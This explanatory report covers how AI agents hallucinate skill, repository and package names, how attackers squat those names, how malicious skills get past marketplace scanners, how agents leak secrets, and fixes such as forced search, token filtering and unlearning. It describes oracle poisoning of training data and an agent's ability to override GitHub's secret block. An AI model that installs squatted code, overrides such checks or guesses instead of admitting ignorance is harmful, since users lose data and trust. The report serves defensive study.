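Spira and colleagues partly blame ClawHub's installation guide, which the agent reads on every request. The word "skill" occurs in it so often that models seem to treat it as filler and leave it out. If so, ClawHub could prevent some of the errors by rewriting the guide. ClawHub is not entirely a third party to the OpenClaw assistant, since OpenClaw provides both. It is a third party to ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, two other assistants that can install skills from it. In 60 attempts with three of the skills, those two assistants produced an unregistered name 58 times.

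*Skills That Don't Exist* measured a different mistake on a larger scale, with 15,000 prompts and 12 configurations. The models recommended skills that had never existed, whereas Spira and colleagues asked for real ones. When a user has asked for a real skill, the marketplace can defend against mistakes by sending the agent to that skill. This defence doesn't work for an invented skill because there is no correct one to send the agent to.

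### Reserving and redirecting names

A platform can reserve the names that agents are likely to get wrong. GitHub's list could be short, because only 18 of the 1,616 distinct addresses that the models gave for the ten new repositories were both available to register and produced by at least two models. GitHub also publishes a list of trending projects, so it could reserve the matching account name as soon as a project became popular.

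But a person or company called Archon, with no connection to the project, might reasonably want that account name. The project itself may want the name once it outgrows its founder's personal account. GitHub could reserve the name for the project's owner and release it if the project falls out of use, although old tutorials and models might still point to it.

ClawHub's staff can already reserve a name, add an alias for it or redirect it. They do this case by case under OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*, after someone files a claim with public evidence, such as a project's GitHub history. The process is meant for disputes over real projects and brands. It doesn't require anyone to predict an agent's mistake, but someone has to notice the problem and file the claim. ClawHub told Spira and colleagues in May that it was considering reserving high-risk aliases.

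Redirection is more helpful than a ban because the user gets the skill they asked for. ClawHub supports redirects too. When an owner renames a skill or merges it into another, the old name redirects to the current one, according to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*. The owner of skill-vetter could probably protect its users by publishing a second skill called vetter and merging it into skill-vetter.

The problem with a redirect is that it installs a skill on the basis of a guess. Two of the other unregistered names in the test were "soup" and "factory", which stood for skill-soup and skill-factory. A recipe writer has at least as good a claim to "soup". If ClawHub redirected that name to skill-soup, someone who wanted recipes would see no error message and would get an unrelated skill with access to their files. An account whose skill attracted several redirects would also become a more valuable target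 for theft.

ClawHub could instead refuse the wrong name and suggest the likely right one. This is safer if a person reads the suggestion, but an agent may accept it without checking.

### Comparing names at publication

*Skills registry threat models* reports that most skill registries that control their own names give each one to whoever asks first, without checking for similar existing names. Some also release deleted names after a fixed period, so an attacker knows when to claim them.

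An ordinary check for misspellings would be worth adding. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) lists 29 malicious skills that imitated ClawHub's name, including "clawhubb" and "cllawhub". But the check would miss "vetter" as an imitation of "skill-vetter", because it is six characters shorter.

Two rules based on the agents' mistakes would do better. ClawHub could remove "skill", "install" and "setup" from existing short names and refuse any new name that matches what is left. It could also write each display name with hyphens, as in duckduckgo-web-search, and refuse new names that match the result. Together these rules would have blocked the wrong names for 12 of the 14 skills that Spira and colleagues tested. Those names received 107 of the 127 misdirected requests. The rules would do worse on other skills because they are fitted to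 these examples.

The second rule would be easy to abuse. Display names on ClawHub don't have to be unique, so anyone could publish a skill with a desirable display name just to block the matching short name. Applying both rules only to popular skills would reduce that problem and leave more ordinary words available. Even then, publishers could make their skills look popular on some registries by inflating the download count, because those registries count anonymous downloads.

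A registry also has to enforce its rules. ClawHub hosts plugins as well as skills, and only the openclaw account may publish a plugin whose name starts with @openclaw, according to OpenClaw's *Using ClawHub*. eSecurity Planet's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* reports that researchers still found 23 plugins from unconnected accounts under the official-looking prefixes @openclaw and @clawhub. ClawHub made changes after the researchers reported the plugins, according to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*.

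Most agents can install a skill straight from a GitHub address. None of these checks helps in that case, and only GitHub's naming rules apply.

### Would unique repository names help?

Spira and colleagues also suggest that a platform like GitHub could drop owner names from repository addresses, or keep them but stop two owners from using the same repository name. With either change, the instruction "clone librepods" could refer to only one repository.

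This would break forks, which are copies of a repository in another person's account that normally keep the original name. Programmers make forks to propose changes to projects they don't control, or to continue abandoned projects. Many unrelated repositories also share plain names like "website".

Exempting forks would make the attack possible again, because an attacker could register the account librepods, fork the real project into it and then change the copy. A narrower rule might work better. GitHub could hold a new account's repository for review if the account and the repository both had the name of a popular project. That would catch librepods/librepods without affecting ordinary forks.

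Unique names also give people a reason to claim good names before anyone else does. Slopsquatting is possible on PyPI even though its names are unique, and agents got ClawHub's short names wrong during the experiments, when those names were unique as well.

### What scanning catches

Marketplaces such as ClawHub also scan skills for malicious content. In early 2026 the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. By 16 February the count was 824 among more than 10,700. Koi sells protection against such software, but other security companies also found malicious skills. The attackers mostly lured users with subjects such as cryptocurrency and YouTube tools. Koi does not report any skills whose names came from a model's mistakes.

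ClawHub then added VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, and ClawScan, its own automated review. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly described one of them in March, yet users could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42's parent company now offers Koi's product, so Koi's and Unit 42's findings are not fully independent.

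Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which the security firm wrote four malicious skills and got past the scanners of ClawHub, Cisco and skills.sh, another marketplace. Three of the four took less than an hour to devise and build. An attacker can keep adjusting a skill until the scanner passes it, and Trail of Bits concludes that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills. The test doesn't show what share of real attacks the scanners stop.

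Making the scanners stricter would block many legitimate skills. Koc and colleagues, who all work for the OpenClaw Foundation or NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills at the end of May 2026. Only 468 skills, or 0.69 percent of the total, were flagged by all three scanners, and 81.9 percent of the flagged skills were flagged by just one. The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal checks bundled files for known malware, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions.

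ClawHub's final automated verdict was "malicious" for 206 skills and "suspicious" for 25,504. Blocking every suspicious skill would remove 38 percent of the marketplace. People had confirmed that some of the skills were malicious, but Koc and colleagues released only the automated labels, so outsiders can't tell how many of the verdicts are false positives. Some legitimate skills look alarming. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's skills for Office documents contain a workaround that would be highly suspicious coming from a stranger. Owners who think ClawHub has wrongly flagged their skill can ask for a new scan, according to OpenClaw's *API and trust*.

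Scanning can also miss squatters whose files are harmless at first. A harmless copy of skill-vetter under the name "vetter" should pass any malware scan, and its owner can add something harmful later. Most skill registries release new versions immediately, without the waiting periods that package installers have begun to offer. A marketplace could use its naming data to identify such names, allow them, and have a person review the first upload and every update.

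According to its documentation, ClawHub has also retired a "dependency registry existence scanner", which, judging by its name, checked whether the packages a skill relied on existed. Such a check could have caught the instruction that used the invented package name react-codeshift before Eriksen registered it. The documentation gives no reason for retiring the scanner.

Trail of Bits advises organizations to avoid the open marketplaces for sensitive work and to keep their own collections of approved skills. This removes most of the naming problem, as long as the agent can install only from the collection. But *skills registry threat models* warns that a "curated" collection is often a list of links whose curator has read the names and descriptions but not the files.

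### Extensions that code editors recommended

A similar case in January 2026 involved no model error. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the AI code editors Cursor, Windsurf, Google Antigravity and Trae were recommending extensions that did not exist in Open VSX, the store they use. An extension is an add-on for the editor that can usually read whatever the programmer can.

All four editors are built on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. Microsoft's licence bars them from its extension store, so they rely on Open VSX, which the Eclipse Foundation runs. But they had inherited Microsoft's fixed list of recommended extensions, some of which had never been published on Open VSX. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* explains that anyone could have claimed the missing names. If a programmer had the PostgreSQL database installed, for instance, the editor would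 recommend an extension that a stranger might have uploaded.

Koi registered six of the names and uploaded empty placeholders. More than 1,000 programmers installed them, although each description made clear the extension did nothing. The Eclipse Foundation then checked the other names on the editors' lists and removed contributors with no official connection to them. Cursor and Google corrected their lists.

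The store could close this gap completely because the wrong recommendations came from a fixed, public list, but no such list exists for a model's mistakes. Still, the installs are good evidence that people trust a name their editor recommends, and they may well give the same trust to a recommendation from a model inside that editor. Nothing in Koi's account suggests that Open VSX now checks new extensions against names that models invent.

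### Apple's and Google's app stores

Apple and Google review apps before publishing them, and their public rules forbid malware, deceptive behaviour and the imitation of other apps. Neither company is known to check for predictable AI failures, though they may do so privately. For example, they could compare a new app's name with names that AI models invent, or test what assistants recommend when a user asks for an app of that kind.

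The rule against imitation would cover some squatters, such as one who used a bank's name and logo, but not one who used a plausible name that a model had made up and nobody owned. An app under that name would not break any rule until it did something harmful, and a reviewer would have no reason to examine it closely.

Amazon's store for Alexa voice apps, called skills, has already had a version of this problem. Koc and colleagues cite research showing that Alexa misheard certain words so consistently that an attacker could publish a skill under the misheard name and receive requests meant for another skill. A reviewer who examines only the app can miss this attack, because the fault lies in how Alexa hears the name. A separate study of more than 90,000 Alexa skills found that vetting was weak and that developers could change what a skill did after Amazon had approved it.

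Phone apps are less exposed for now. A person usually searches the store and sees several results, with publishers and ratings, so a wrong name can still lead to the right app. An agent may install a skill without showing the user any of this information.

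## Code hosts that catch leaked passwords and keys

Coding assistants also make the predictable mistake of writing passwords and access keys directly into code, which the programmer then publishes. An access key is a string of characters that a program sends to an online service to identify the account it is acting for. Anyone who copies the key can use the account, so an attacker only needs to watch for keys in newly published code.

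Programmers leaked keys this way long before they had AI models, and code hosts had already built a defence. GitHub calls its version secret scanning, where a "secret" is any password or key.

### Following one key

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to make an online shop send receipts, and pastes the shop's key for an email service into the chat. The assistant puts the key in the code, when it should have made the program read it from outside the code. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched a collection of coding conversations with AI models and confirmed real keys in 111 of them. In 84 of those, the user had supplied the key.

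1. The email company has already told GitHub what its keys look like. To join the scheme described in GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program*, a company that issues keys sends in a search pattern, a test account and a web address for messages. GitHub recommends keys with a distinctive prefix, a long random part and a checksum, which is a few characters calculated from the rest.

2. The programmer tries to upload ("push") the code to a public repository. GitHub compares it with the patterns, finds the key and refuses the upload, with a message explaining why. According to GitHub's *What is push protection?*, this block is on by default for public repositories. It also covers agents that work through GitHub's MCP server, its connection for AI applications. If the programmer now takes the key out, nobody else ever sees it.

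3. The programmer is in a hurry and overrides the block. GitHub scans the newly public code within seconds, by the account of Hutchings (2019) on the company's blog. If the repository has its own protection turned on, GitHub also records an alert and emails the administrators who are watching it.

4. GitHub sends the email company the key, its type and the address of the page it was on. The message carries a digital signature, so the company can check that it came from GitHub.

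5. The email company confirms that the key is real. It can then revoke the key, issue a new one or contact the shop, as GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners* explains. If it revokes the key, every copy stops working, including any that an attacker has made. The shop can't send receipts until the programmer installs a new key.

GitHub's own access tokens show how precise a pattern can be. The old ones were 40 characters long and looked exactly like the hashes (digital fingerprints) that appear throughout ordinary code. In 2021 GitHub switched to tokens with a prefix such as `ghp_`, followed by 30 random characters and a six-character checksum. It expected the prefix alone to cut false positives to 0.5 percent. The checksum has 32 bits, so a random string with the right prefix and length would pass about once in 4.3 billion tries.

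### How often does AI-assisted code leak secrets?

The largest count comes from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection. The report found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. The number of commits grew by 43 percent, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6 percent. These secrets either got past GitHub's block or are of types it doesn't cover.

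GitGuardian looked separately at commits that name Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author. The best academic comparison is *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), which searched the lines added in 8,933 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) for patterns that look like credentials. It compared pull requests from five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) with human ones from some of the same repositories.

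| Measurement | AI-assisted | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian: Claude Code commits, 2025 | 3.2% | 1.5% (all commits) |
| GitGuardian: Claude Code commits, August 2025 | 31 secrets per 1,000 | about 13 per 1,000 (human) |
| GitGuardian: Claude Code commits, December 2025 | 13 secrets per 1,000 | about 13 per 1,000 (human) |
| Kraishan: five agents, December 2024 to July 2025 | 0.9% | 2.2% (human) |
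| Kraishan: Claude Code only, same period | 3.3% | 2.2% (human) |

The figure in the first row made the headlines, but it is inconsistent with the next two rows. The yearly average of 3.2 percent is 32 per 1,000, which can't be right if the worst month was 31. GitGuardian must have counted the yearly and monthly rates differently, and it doesn't explain how.

The monthly series is more useful, and shows Claude Code leaking at 2.4 times the human rate per commit in August and at about the same rate by December. Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as human ones for much of the year, so in August it leaked perhaps 1.2 times as much per line. GitGuardian notes that the decline coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September, but says changes in how people worked could also explain it.

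GitGuardian has an interest in alarming numbers, and its report ends with an offer of a free trial. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) treats the company's previous count as a vendor's measurement, separate from peer-reviewed research. The December figure is more believable because it weakens the company's sales pitch. The label is also a weakness, because if a programmer removes it, the commit may count as human, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

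By contrast, Kraishan found credentials less than half as often in the pull requests of all five agents taken together as in human ones. The study covers only repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of likes), whose owners may be more careful than most, and Kraishan did not check whether the credentials were real. The 3.3 percent figure for Claude Code represents about eight of 241 pull requests. Claude Code's pull requests were also much longer than human ones, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52.

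So the evidence doesn't support the general claim that AI assistants leak twice as many secrets. Claude Code probably did leak more per commit in mid-2025, largely because it wrote more code at a time. Neither source has data on agents from 2026.

It is also often unclear who made the mistake. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) examined risky files, such as configuration files and scripts, in 4,022 pull requests by agents. Two language models flagged possible secrets, of which 74 were genuine. Humans had added 50 of them and agents 24. Reviewers and automated tools commented on only 14 before the code was merged. But a chart on the paper's poster labels the other 60 "silently removed", so somebody may have noticed some of them without commenting.

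*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) counted 48 hard-coded credentials, 40 of them in Copilot pull requests that the projects had rejected. Human review can keep such code out of a project, but in a public repository anyone could already have read it, so the owner would still need to revoke any real key.

Some leaks happen because people follow official instructions. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, including 2,117 that still worked, and noted that popular setup guides tell users to put the key in the file. A model trained on such guides may well give the same advice.

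### Why keys are easier to police than names

GitHub can detect a leaked key without predicting what a model will do, because the issuer designed the key to be recognisable. The scanner works the same way whether a person or a model put the key there. Hardly anyone has a good reason to publish a working key. By contrast, npm would have had to predict that a model would invent the package name react-codeshift in order to block it, and might have refused a name that an honest author wanted.

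GitHub can ask the company that issued a suspected key whether it works. This service covered OpenAI's and Stripe's keys by early 2024, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning adds validity checks for Stripe, Telegram, SendGrid, and more* (2024). Issuers can also tell GitHub which of its reports were wrong, so that it can improve the patterns it uses to detect keys. Hallucinated package names can't be checked this way because they have no owner to ask.

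Issuers also have their own reasons to act. A thief with a stolen key can run up a customer's bill or send spam through the issuer's servers, and the issuer can stop this without finding the thief. Joining takes little work. Hutchings describes it as some paperwork, a search pattern and an address for the messages.

A joint study by GitGuardian and Google shows how much it helps to tell the issuer about a leak. GitGuardian and Google found leaked private keys for website certificates, which browsers use to confirm they have reached the right site. About 2,600 of the certificates were still valid in September 2025. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 affected organizations, and fewer than 10 percent responded. It then contacted the certificate authorities that had issued the certificates, which revoked them all. Industry rules require certificate authorities to do this, so a voluntary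 scheme might not work as well.

If a business depends on a leaked key, revoking the key without warning can also do harm by taking the business offline. GitHub therefore advises people to consider replacing a compromised GitHub token before reporting it.

### What the scanners miss

An ordinary password has no prefix or checksum, and secrets without a recognisable format made up 44.6 percent of those GitGuardian found in 2025. GitHub uses an AI model to look for passwords, but GitHub's *Secret scanning detects generic passwords with AI (public beta)* (2024) says that the block before upload did not cover them and that only paying customers could use the feature. GitHub's managers had told InfoQ (2023) that the block "only blocks secrets with low false positive rates", which rules out most guesses about passwords.

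Even a key with a known format can get through. GitHub's *Secret scanning expands default pattern and push protection support* (2025) lists one Buildkite token among the secrets that GitHub detects but does not block. New companies are a particular problem because their keys become popular before scanners fully support them. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked DeepSeek keys in 2025. *GitHub Adds 28 Secret Detectors Including Snowflake and Vercel API Keys* (Hisokawa, 2026) reports that GitHub did not start checking whether DeepSeek keys still work until March 2026.

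Models also make up passwords, and these are predictable in the same way as package names, because a language model picks likely characters. GitGuardian's *The Bot Left a Fingerprint* credits the security company Irregular with showing this in February 2026. GitGuardian then built a statistical test for such passwords and ran it on 34 million passwords from GitHub. According to NHIMG, a model probably generated about 28,000 of them, or fewer than one in 1,000. An attacker could ask a model for passwords many times and try the most common answers on real accounts. Secret scanning can't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to see the victim's code.

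Private copies of secrets are another gap. GitHub notifies issuers only about secrets in public places, including public npm packages. It scans a private repository only if an administrator turns scanning on, and then it alerts the administrators and the person who added the secret. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 percent of internal repositories, compared with 5.6 percent of public ones. The internal repositories probably belong to GitGuardian's customers, who may not be typical. It also found that 28 percent of the incidents it recorded happened entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira.

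Agent skills leak secrets in ways that most scanners don't look for. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that a skill may contain a key in its plain-English instructions, or print one on the screen, where the agent reads it into its working memory. In May 2026 GitHub made secret scanning generally available through its MCP server. InfoQ's *GitHub Expands Secret Scanning with General Availability of MCP Server Integration* (2026) describes this as a way to find exposed secrets earlier in agents' work.

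By default, anyone who can change a protected repository can also override the block by choosing one of three reasons: the secret is for tests, it is a false positive, or "I'll fix it later". GitHub marks the alert as closed for the first two, so a false excuse leaves no open alert to follow up on. If only the default protection for public repositories is on, an override creates no alert. An agent with a programmer's access could presumably override the block too. Organizations can require a second person to approve each override.

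KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in May that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had turned off the protection and published the agency's credentials on a public GitHub profile called "Private-CISA". They included passwords for dozens of internal systems and keys to cloud accounts. Some still worked after the repository came down, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA GitHub Leak Exposes AWS GovCloud Secrets*. Neither outlet connects the leak to an AI assistant, but it shows a limit of the scheme, because a password for an agency's internal system has no outside issuer for GitHub to notify.

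Many other leaked secrets stay usable because nobody revokes them. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64 percent still worked.

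## What model developers and application makers can fix

Unit 42 calls the flaw behind phantom domains "inherently unpatchable", because models trained on human writing will produce plausible addresses for brands and products. If that is right, third parties will have to block these domains indefinitely. But if model developers and application makers can remove most of the errors themselves, third parties will mainly have to handle those that remain.

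Unit 42's own data doesn't support such a strong claim. The two models it tested answered the same prompts, but one gave a much larger share of dead addresses. Unit 42 also ignored every response in which a model gave no address or admitted that it didn't know one, so the study can't show how much it would help if models admitted ignorance more often, which is an obvious fix.

### Why models guess

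In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a developer fits a model to an enormous amount of text. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, proved that this produces errors even if the text contains none. The errors come mainly from facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

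The owner of a GitHub repository is much the same kind of fact, since nothing about the name librepods suggests the account kavishdevar. A model can't deduce the owner if it wasn't in its training data, so it has to look it up or say that it doesn't know.

This proof covers only pretraining. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for "base models", which have had no further training. Their counterexample is a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Such a program would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor assistant.

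Developers could discourage guessing in the later stages of training, but the usual tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that is 30 percent sure of an answer can expect 0.3 points for guessing and none for declining. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, then:

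expected score for guessing = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

A test can penalize wrong answers so that a model gains on average by answering only when its confidence is above a set threshold. With a threshold of 50 percent, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining scores zero. Guessing at 30 percent confidence then scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the model does better to decline. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues for using this rule in the main tests, including a well-known test of software repair, because developers could ignore a separate hallucination test and keep optimizing for the main scores.

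Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, made a similar argument when it introduced AA-Omniscience, a test that deducts points for wrong answers. The company also reports a guessing rate, which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. In its results from late October 2026, the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November it was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If Argon and Astra each knew 60 of 100 answers, Argon would give one or two wrong answers and Astra about 24.

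Google's rate has also changed quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) measured 88 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the next version's rate was 38 percentage points lower. Guessing therefore depends heavily on how a developer builds and trains a model, though it isn't clear from these results which changes lowered the rate.

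A model can have a low guessing rate and still know little. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1 percent, in an earlier ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. Rates from different tests also aren't comparable. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent and later 2 percent, far below the rate Artificial Analysis found for Astra's successor.

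AA-Omniscience also tests factual recall, not package names. The five models in Churilov's study differed far less on package names, though the study predates the models in the October and November results. Artificial Analysis itself considers it useful for a model to attempt coding tasks it may fail. A package name is a fact inside a coding task, so a developer could train a model to decline trivia questions without stopping it from guessing package names.

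### Searching before fetching

An application maker can reduce the damage without changing the model, by making the agent search for a name before it fetches anything. Spira and colleagues suggest adding examples of this to the agent's instructions, and enforcing it at three points:

1. The application looks for words such as "clone", "install" or "fetch" in the user's request.
2. It checks the agent's plan for a step that fetches something.
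3. The tool that does the fetching refuses to run until the agent has searched.

The third is the most reliable, because it works even if the model ignores its instructions.

Spira and colleagues measured what happened when agents chose to search, though they didn't build this system. In 1,381 runs, Cursor CLI, the command-line version of the Cursor coding assistant, gave a usable repository address. The address was right in 877 of the 939 runs with a search (93.4 percent), but in only 4 of the 442 without one. The agent decided when to search, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but such a large difference is hard to explain unless searching improved accuracy.

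They also compared two versions of Cursor CLI, from January and April 2026, using the same model (Gemini 3 Flash) and the same repository (librepods). Each wording of the request was run 20 times. The January version seldom searched and was never right. It gave the wrong owner in 65 to 75 percent of runs and no usable address in the rest. The April version searched in 95 percent of runs when told to "clone librepods", and only 5.6 percent of its addresses (1 of 18) were wrong. But when asked to "print a shell command to clone librepods", it searched in only 10 percent of runs and was wrong 90 percent of the time.

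The effect of the wording also depends on the model. These are the shares of wrong addresses in the April version:

| Request | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clone librepods" | 6% | 100% | 6% |
| "I need to clone librepods" | 26% | 65% | 0% |
| "what's the git clone command for librepods" | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| "write a shell command to clone librepods" | 60% | 15% | 53% |
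| "print a shell command to clone librepods" | 90% | 20% | 100% |

Sonnet never searched when told to clone the repository but usually did when asked to print the command. The other two models showed the opposite pattern. An application maker who tested only one wording, or only one model, could easily think the problem was solved.

The last two requests also expose a gap in the third enforcement point. If the agent only prints a command, it doesn't use the fetching tool, and the user may paste the command into a terminal. The application would have to catch the request itself or check the command before displaying it.

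Searching can also return the wrong project. When told to clone a repository called antigravity-manager, Gemini searched every time and still gave a wrong address in 55 percent of cases. Spira and colleagues attribute this to a name collision that a search can't resolve.

On ClawHub, three popular skills with Chinese documentation did not appear in the first ten search results for requests using their English display names. The researchers' squatted copies came first, scoring more than twice as high as the runner-up. An agent required to search and take the top result would have installed the squatted copy. The agent also needs to check who published the skill and ask the user if there is any doubt.

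Changing the instructions an agent reads may only replace one error with another. When Spira and colleagues asked six chat models for a command to install skill-vetter without showing them ClawHub's installation guide, none produced the wrong name "vetter", but some invented npm packages or web addresses.

### Allowing only names on a list

Whoever runs a model can also prevent it from writing an unlisted package name. *PackMonitor* does this while the model generates its answer in tokens, which are pieces of text often a few letters long. When the model begins a `pip install` command, the program checks each possible next token against a list of 706,618 PyPI names. It sets a token's probability to zero if no listed name could follow from it, and lets the name end only when it matches a listed name in full. It does not restrict what the model writes outside install commands.

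In tests on five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of hallucinated packages fell from between 3 and 8 percent to zero. This added 0.05 to 0.6 seconds to the average answer. Other methods helped less. Showing DeepSeek-Coder a selection of real package names before it answered reduced its rate from 8.4 to 5.8 percent, and asking it to check its own answer reduced it to 7.6 percent. Self-checking also removed many of the rarer names, so each remaining name came up slightly more often (2.4 times instead of 2.1), which is not reassuring if an attacker is looking for repeated names.

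The result of zero hallucinated packages is strong evidence against calling the problem "unpatchable", but it follows almost directly from the design. The program blocks every package name that isn't on the list, and those are the names that count as hallucinated. If the filter stops a model from writing google-protobuf, one of the paper's examples, the model has to write another name, which might be the right package or just one that exists. CodeLlama recommended 1,514 packages with the filter and 1,004 without it, so at least for that model, the filter did more than replace invented names.

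The filter also does not apply to import lines, where most code names its packages. If the list includes a squatter's package, the filter will let the model recommend it. An older list would exclude recent squatters but would also block recent legitimate packages.

### Training the invented names away

A model developer can instead change the model so that it produces fewer invented names in the first place. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, do this with a method called adaptive unlearning:

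1. They choose 20 Python programming requests for which the model names at least one real package and one invented one.
2. The model writes code for each request. A program then asks it which packages the code requires and which others would be useful.
3. The program looks up every name in a saved copy of PyPI's list.
4. It sorts the tokens of the answer into real package names, invented package names and everything else. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, and keeps the rest close to what the model wrote before.
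5. The model trains on the same answers several times before writing new ones. With only one pass, 13.8 percent of packages were still hallucinated. With 14 passes, the figure was 4.0 percent.
6. When a request no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process continues. This makes it harder for the model to learn only the exact wording.

Training adjusts the model to reduce a single number, the loss:

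loss = 1.00 × (error on real names) + 1.25 × (penalty for invented names) + 1.00 × (error on all other text)

The last term was essential. The first version of the method left it out, and the model became much worse at coding and sometimes kept writing without stopping.

The researchers tried the method on two DeepSeek coding models, with these results:

| Model | Hallucinated packages, before → after | Average coding score, before → after |
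|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 21.2% → 2.6% | 67.0 → 68.6 |
| 16 billion parameters | 27.8% → 6.1% | 77.4 → 73.2 |

The smaller model's average score on the four coding tests didn't fall, though it did worse on one of them. The larger model lost about four points. Spracklen and colleagues suspect the larger model did worse because it uses only a small part of its network for each token, which spreads the training unevenly, but they didn't test that explanation.

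The starting rates are high because the requests were deliberately chosen to produce many invented names. A more serious limitation is that the test set was 40 rewordings of the same 20 requests, so the models had trained on the tasks, though not on those wordings. The results show that the fix still works when a request is reworded, but not how well it works on a different task. The smaller model's responses to ordinary instructions also changed considerably, and coding tests might not reveal any harm from that.

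This team also has not tried it on a leading model, because retraining one would have taken more computing power than the team had. A large developer could run the experiment.

### When the registry teaches the wrong lesson

Adaptive unlearning treats a package name as real if it is on PyPI's list. Suppose a model tends to invent the name mcp-verify. Before May 2026, the name wasn't on the list, so training would have discouraged it. The SquatGuard volunteers then registered it to protect users, so the same training with a newer copy of the list would teach the model to recommend it more often. An attacker's registration would have the same effect.

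Spracklen and colleagues call this "oracle poisoning" and warn that nothing in the training process would reveal it. The defender's method therefore matters to the developer. A name banned by PyPI stays missing, so the model correctly learns that the package doesn't exist, but a placeholder like npm's would count as a real package unless the developer filtered it out.

Poisoning would probably be rare at present, because in Churilov's data people registered only about 1 percent of the hallucinated names within six months. They registered one of the 104 names that all five models share, which is also about 1 percent, so there is no sign yet that attackers favour the most valuable names. Attackers would have more reason to target those names if developers began training on registry lists.

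Spracklen and colleagues recommend using a copy of the registry that someone has checked for such registrations. An old copy isn't enough on its own, because it may contain malware that the registry later removed, and models still suggest some of those names. Churilov's date checks would be a good start. That study also consulted a database of known malware and separated out npm's placeholders.

Mistakes in the training data are also slow to correct. An operator using PackMonitor can delete a bad name from the list the same day, but a model trained to recommend that name will keep doing so until the developer retrains it. Anyone who has already downloaded the model will still have the faulty copy.

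### What the fixes leave

Errors in package and repository names can be patched. An application that searches before fetching, checks the publisher and filters install commands should prevent most of them, even with a model that makes many. The remaining errors are mostly names that exist but are wrong: a squatter's package, an unrelated project with the same name, or a real package that does something else.

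Unit 42's case is stronger for web domains. PackMonitor works because a registry can list every valid package name. A list of registered domains would be much less useful, because phishing sites' domains are registered too, and a bank's customer needs the one that belongs to the bank. An assistant could consult a list of official login pages for large brands, but such a list would be hard to maintain for every small credit union. Searching isn't a complete answer either, since Perplexity linked to the fake Wells Fargo page. None of the experiments on searching, filtering or unlearning covered domains, so their effect on phantom domains is unknown.

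Model developers also can't fix copies of old models that people have already downloaded. PackMonitor lists 10 million downloads for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that Meta released in July 2024, and reports that 5.7 percent of the packages the model recommended in the paper's test were hallucinated. Meta can publish a better model, and people who still run the old one could add a filter themselves, if they know about the problem and care enough to fix it.

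Application makers can help some of these users by forcing a search, which works with old models as well as new ones. This doesn't help someone who runs the model without such an application and copies its commands by hand. Fixing a model also doesn't remove the mistakes it has already written into public files, such as the react-codeshift command that Eriksen found. Another agent can run that command even if its own model would never have invented the name.

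## How reports and lists of failures are shared

Outside researchers find many of the mistakes AI models make, but they have to tell someone who can act on them, such as a model developer that can train the mistake away or a registry that can ban a predicted name. In two cases from 2026, the researchers published whom they told and what answers they got.

### Ten replies to one report

Spira and colleagues reported their experiments with wrongly guessed repository and skill names to the companies and projects involved. Their paper prints ten replies:

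| From | Date (2026) | Answer | Ground given | Referred to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4 February | Not a security risk, no reward | Anyone may create a repository under a free name; the risk comes from models and agents | Nobody |
| Cline | 4 March | Will consider warnings or guardrails | Hallucination and prompt injection are risks in any use of language models | Nobody |
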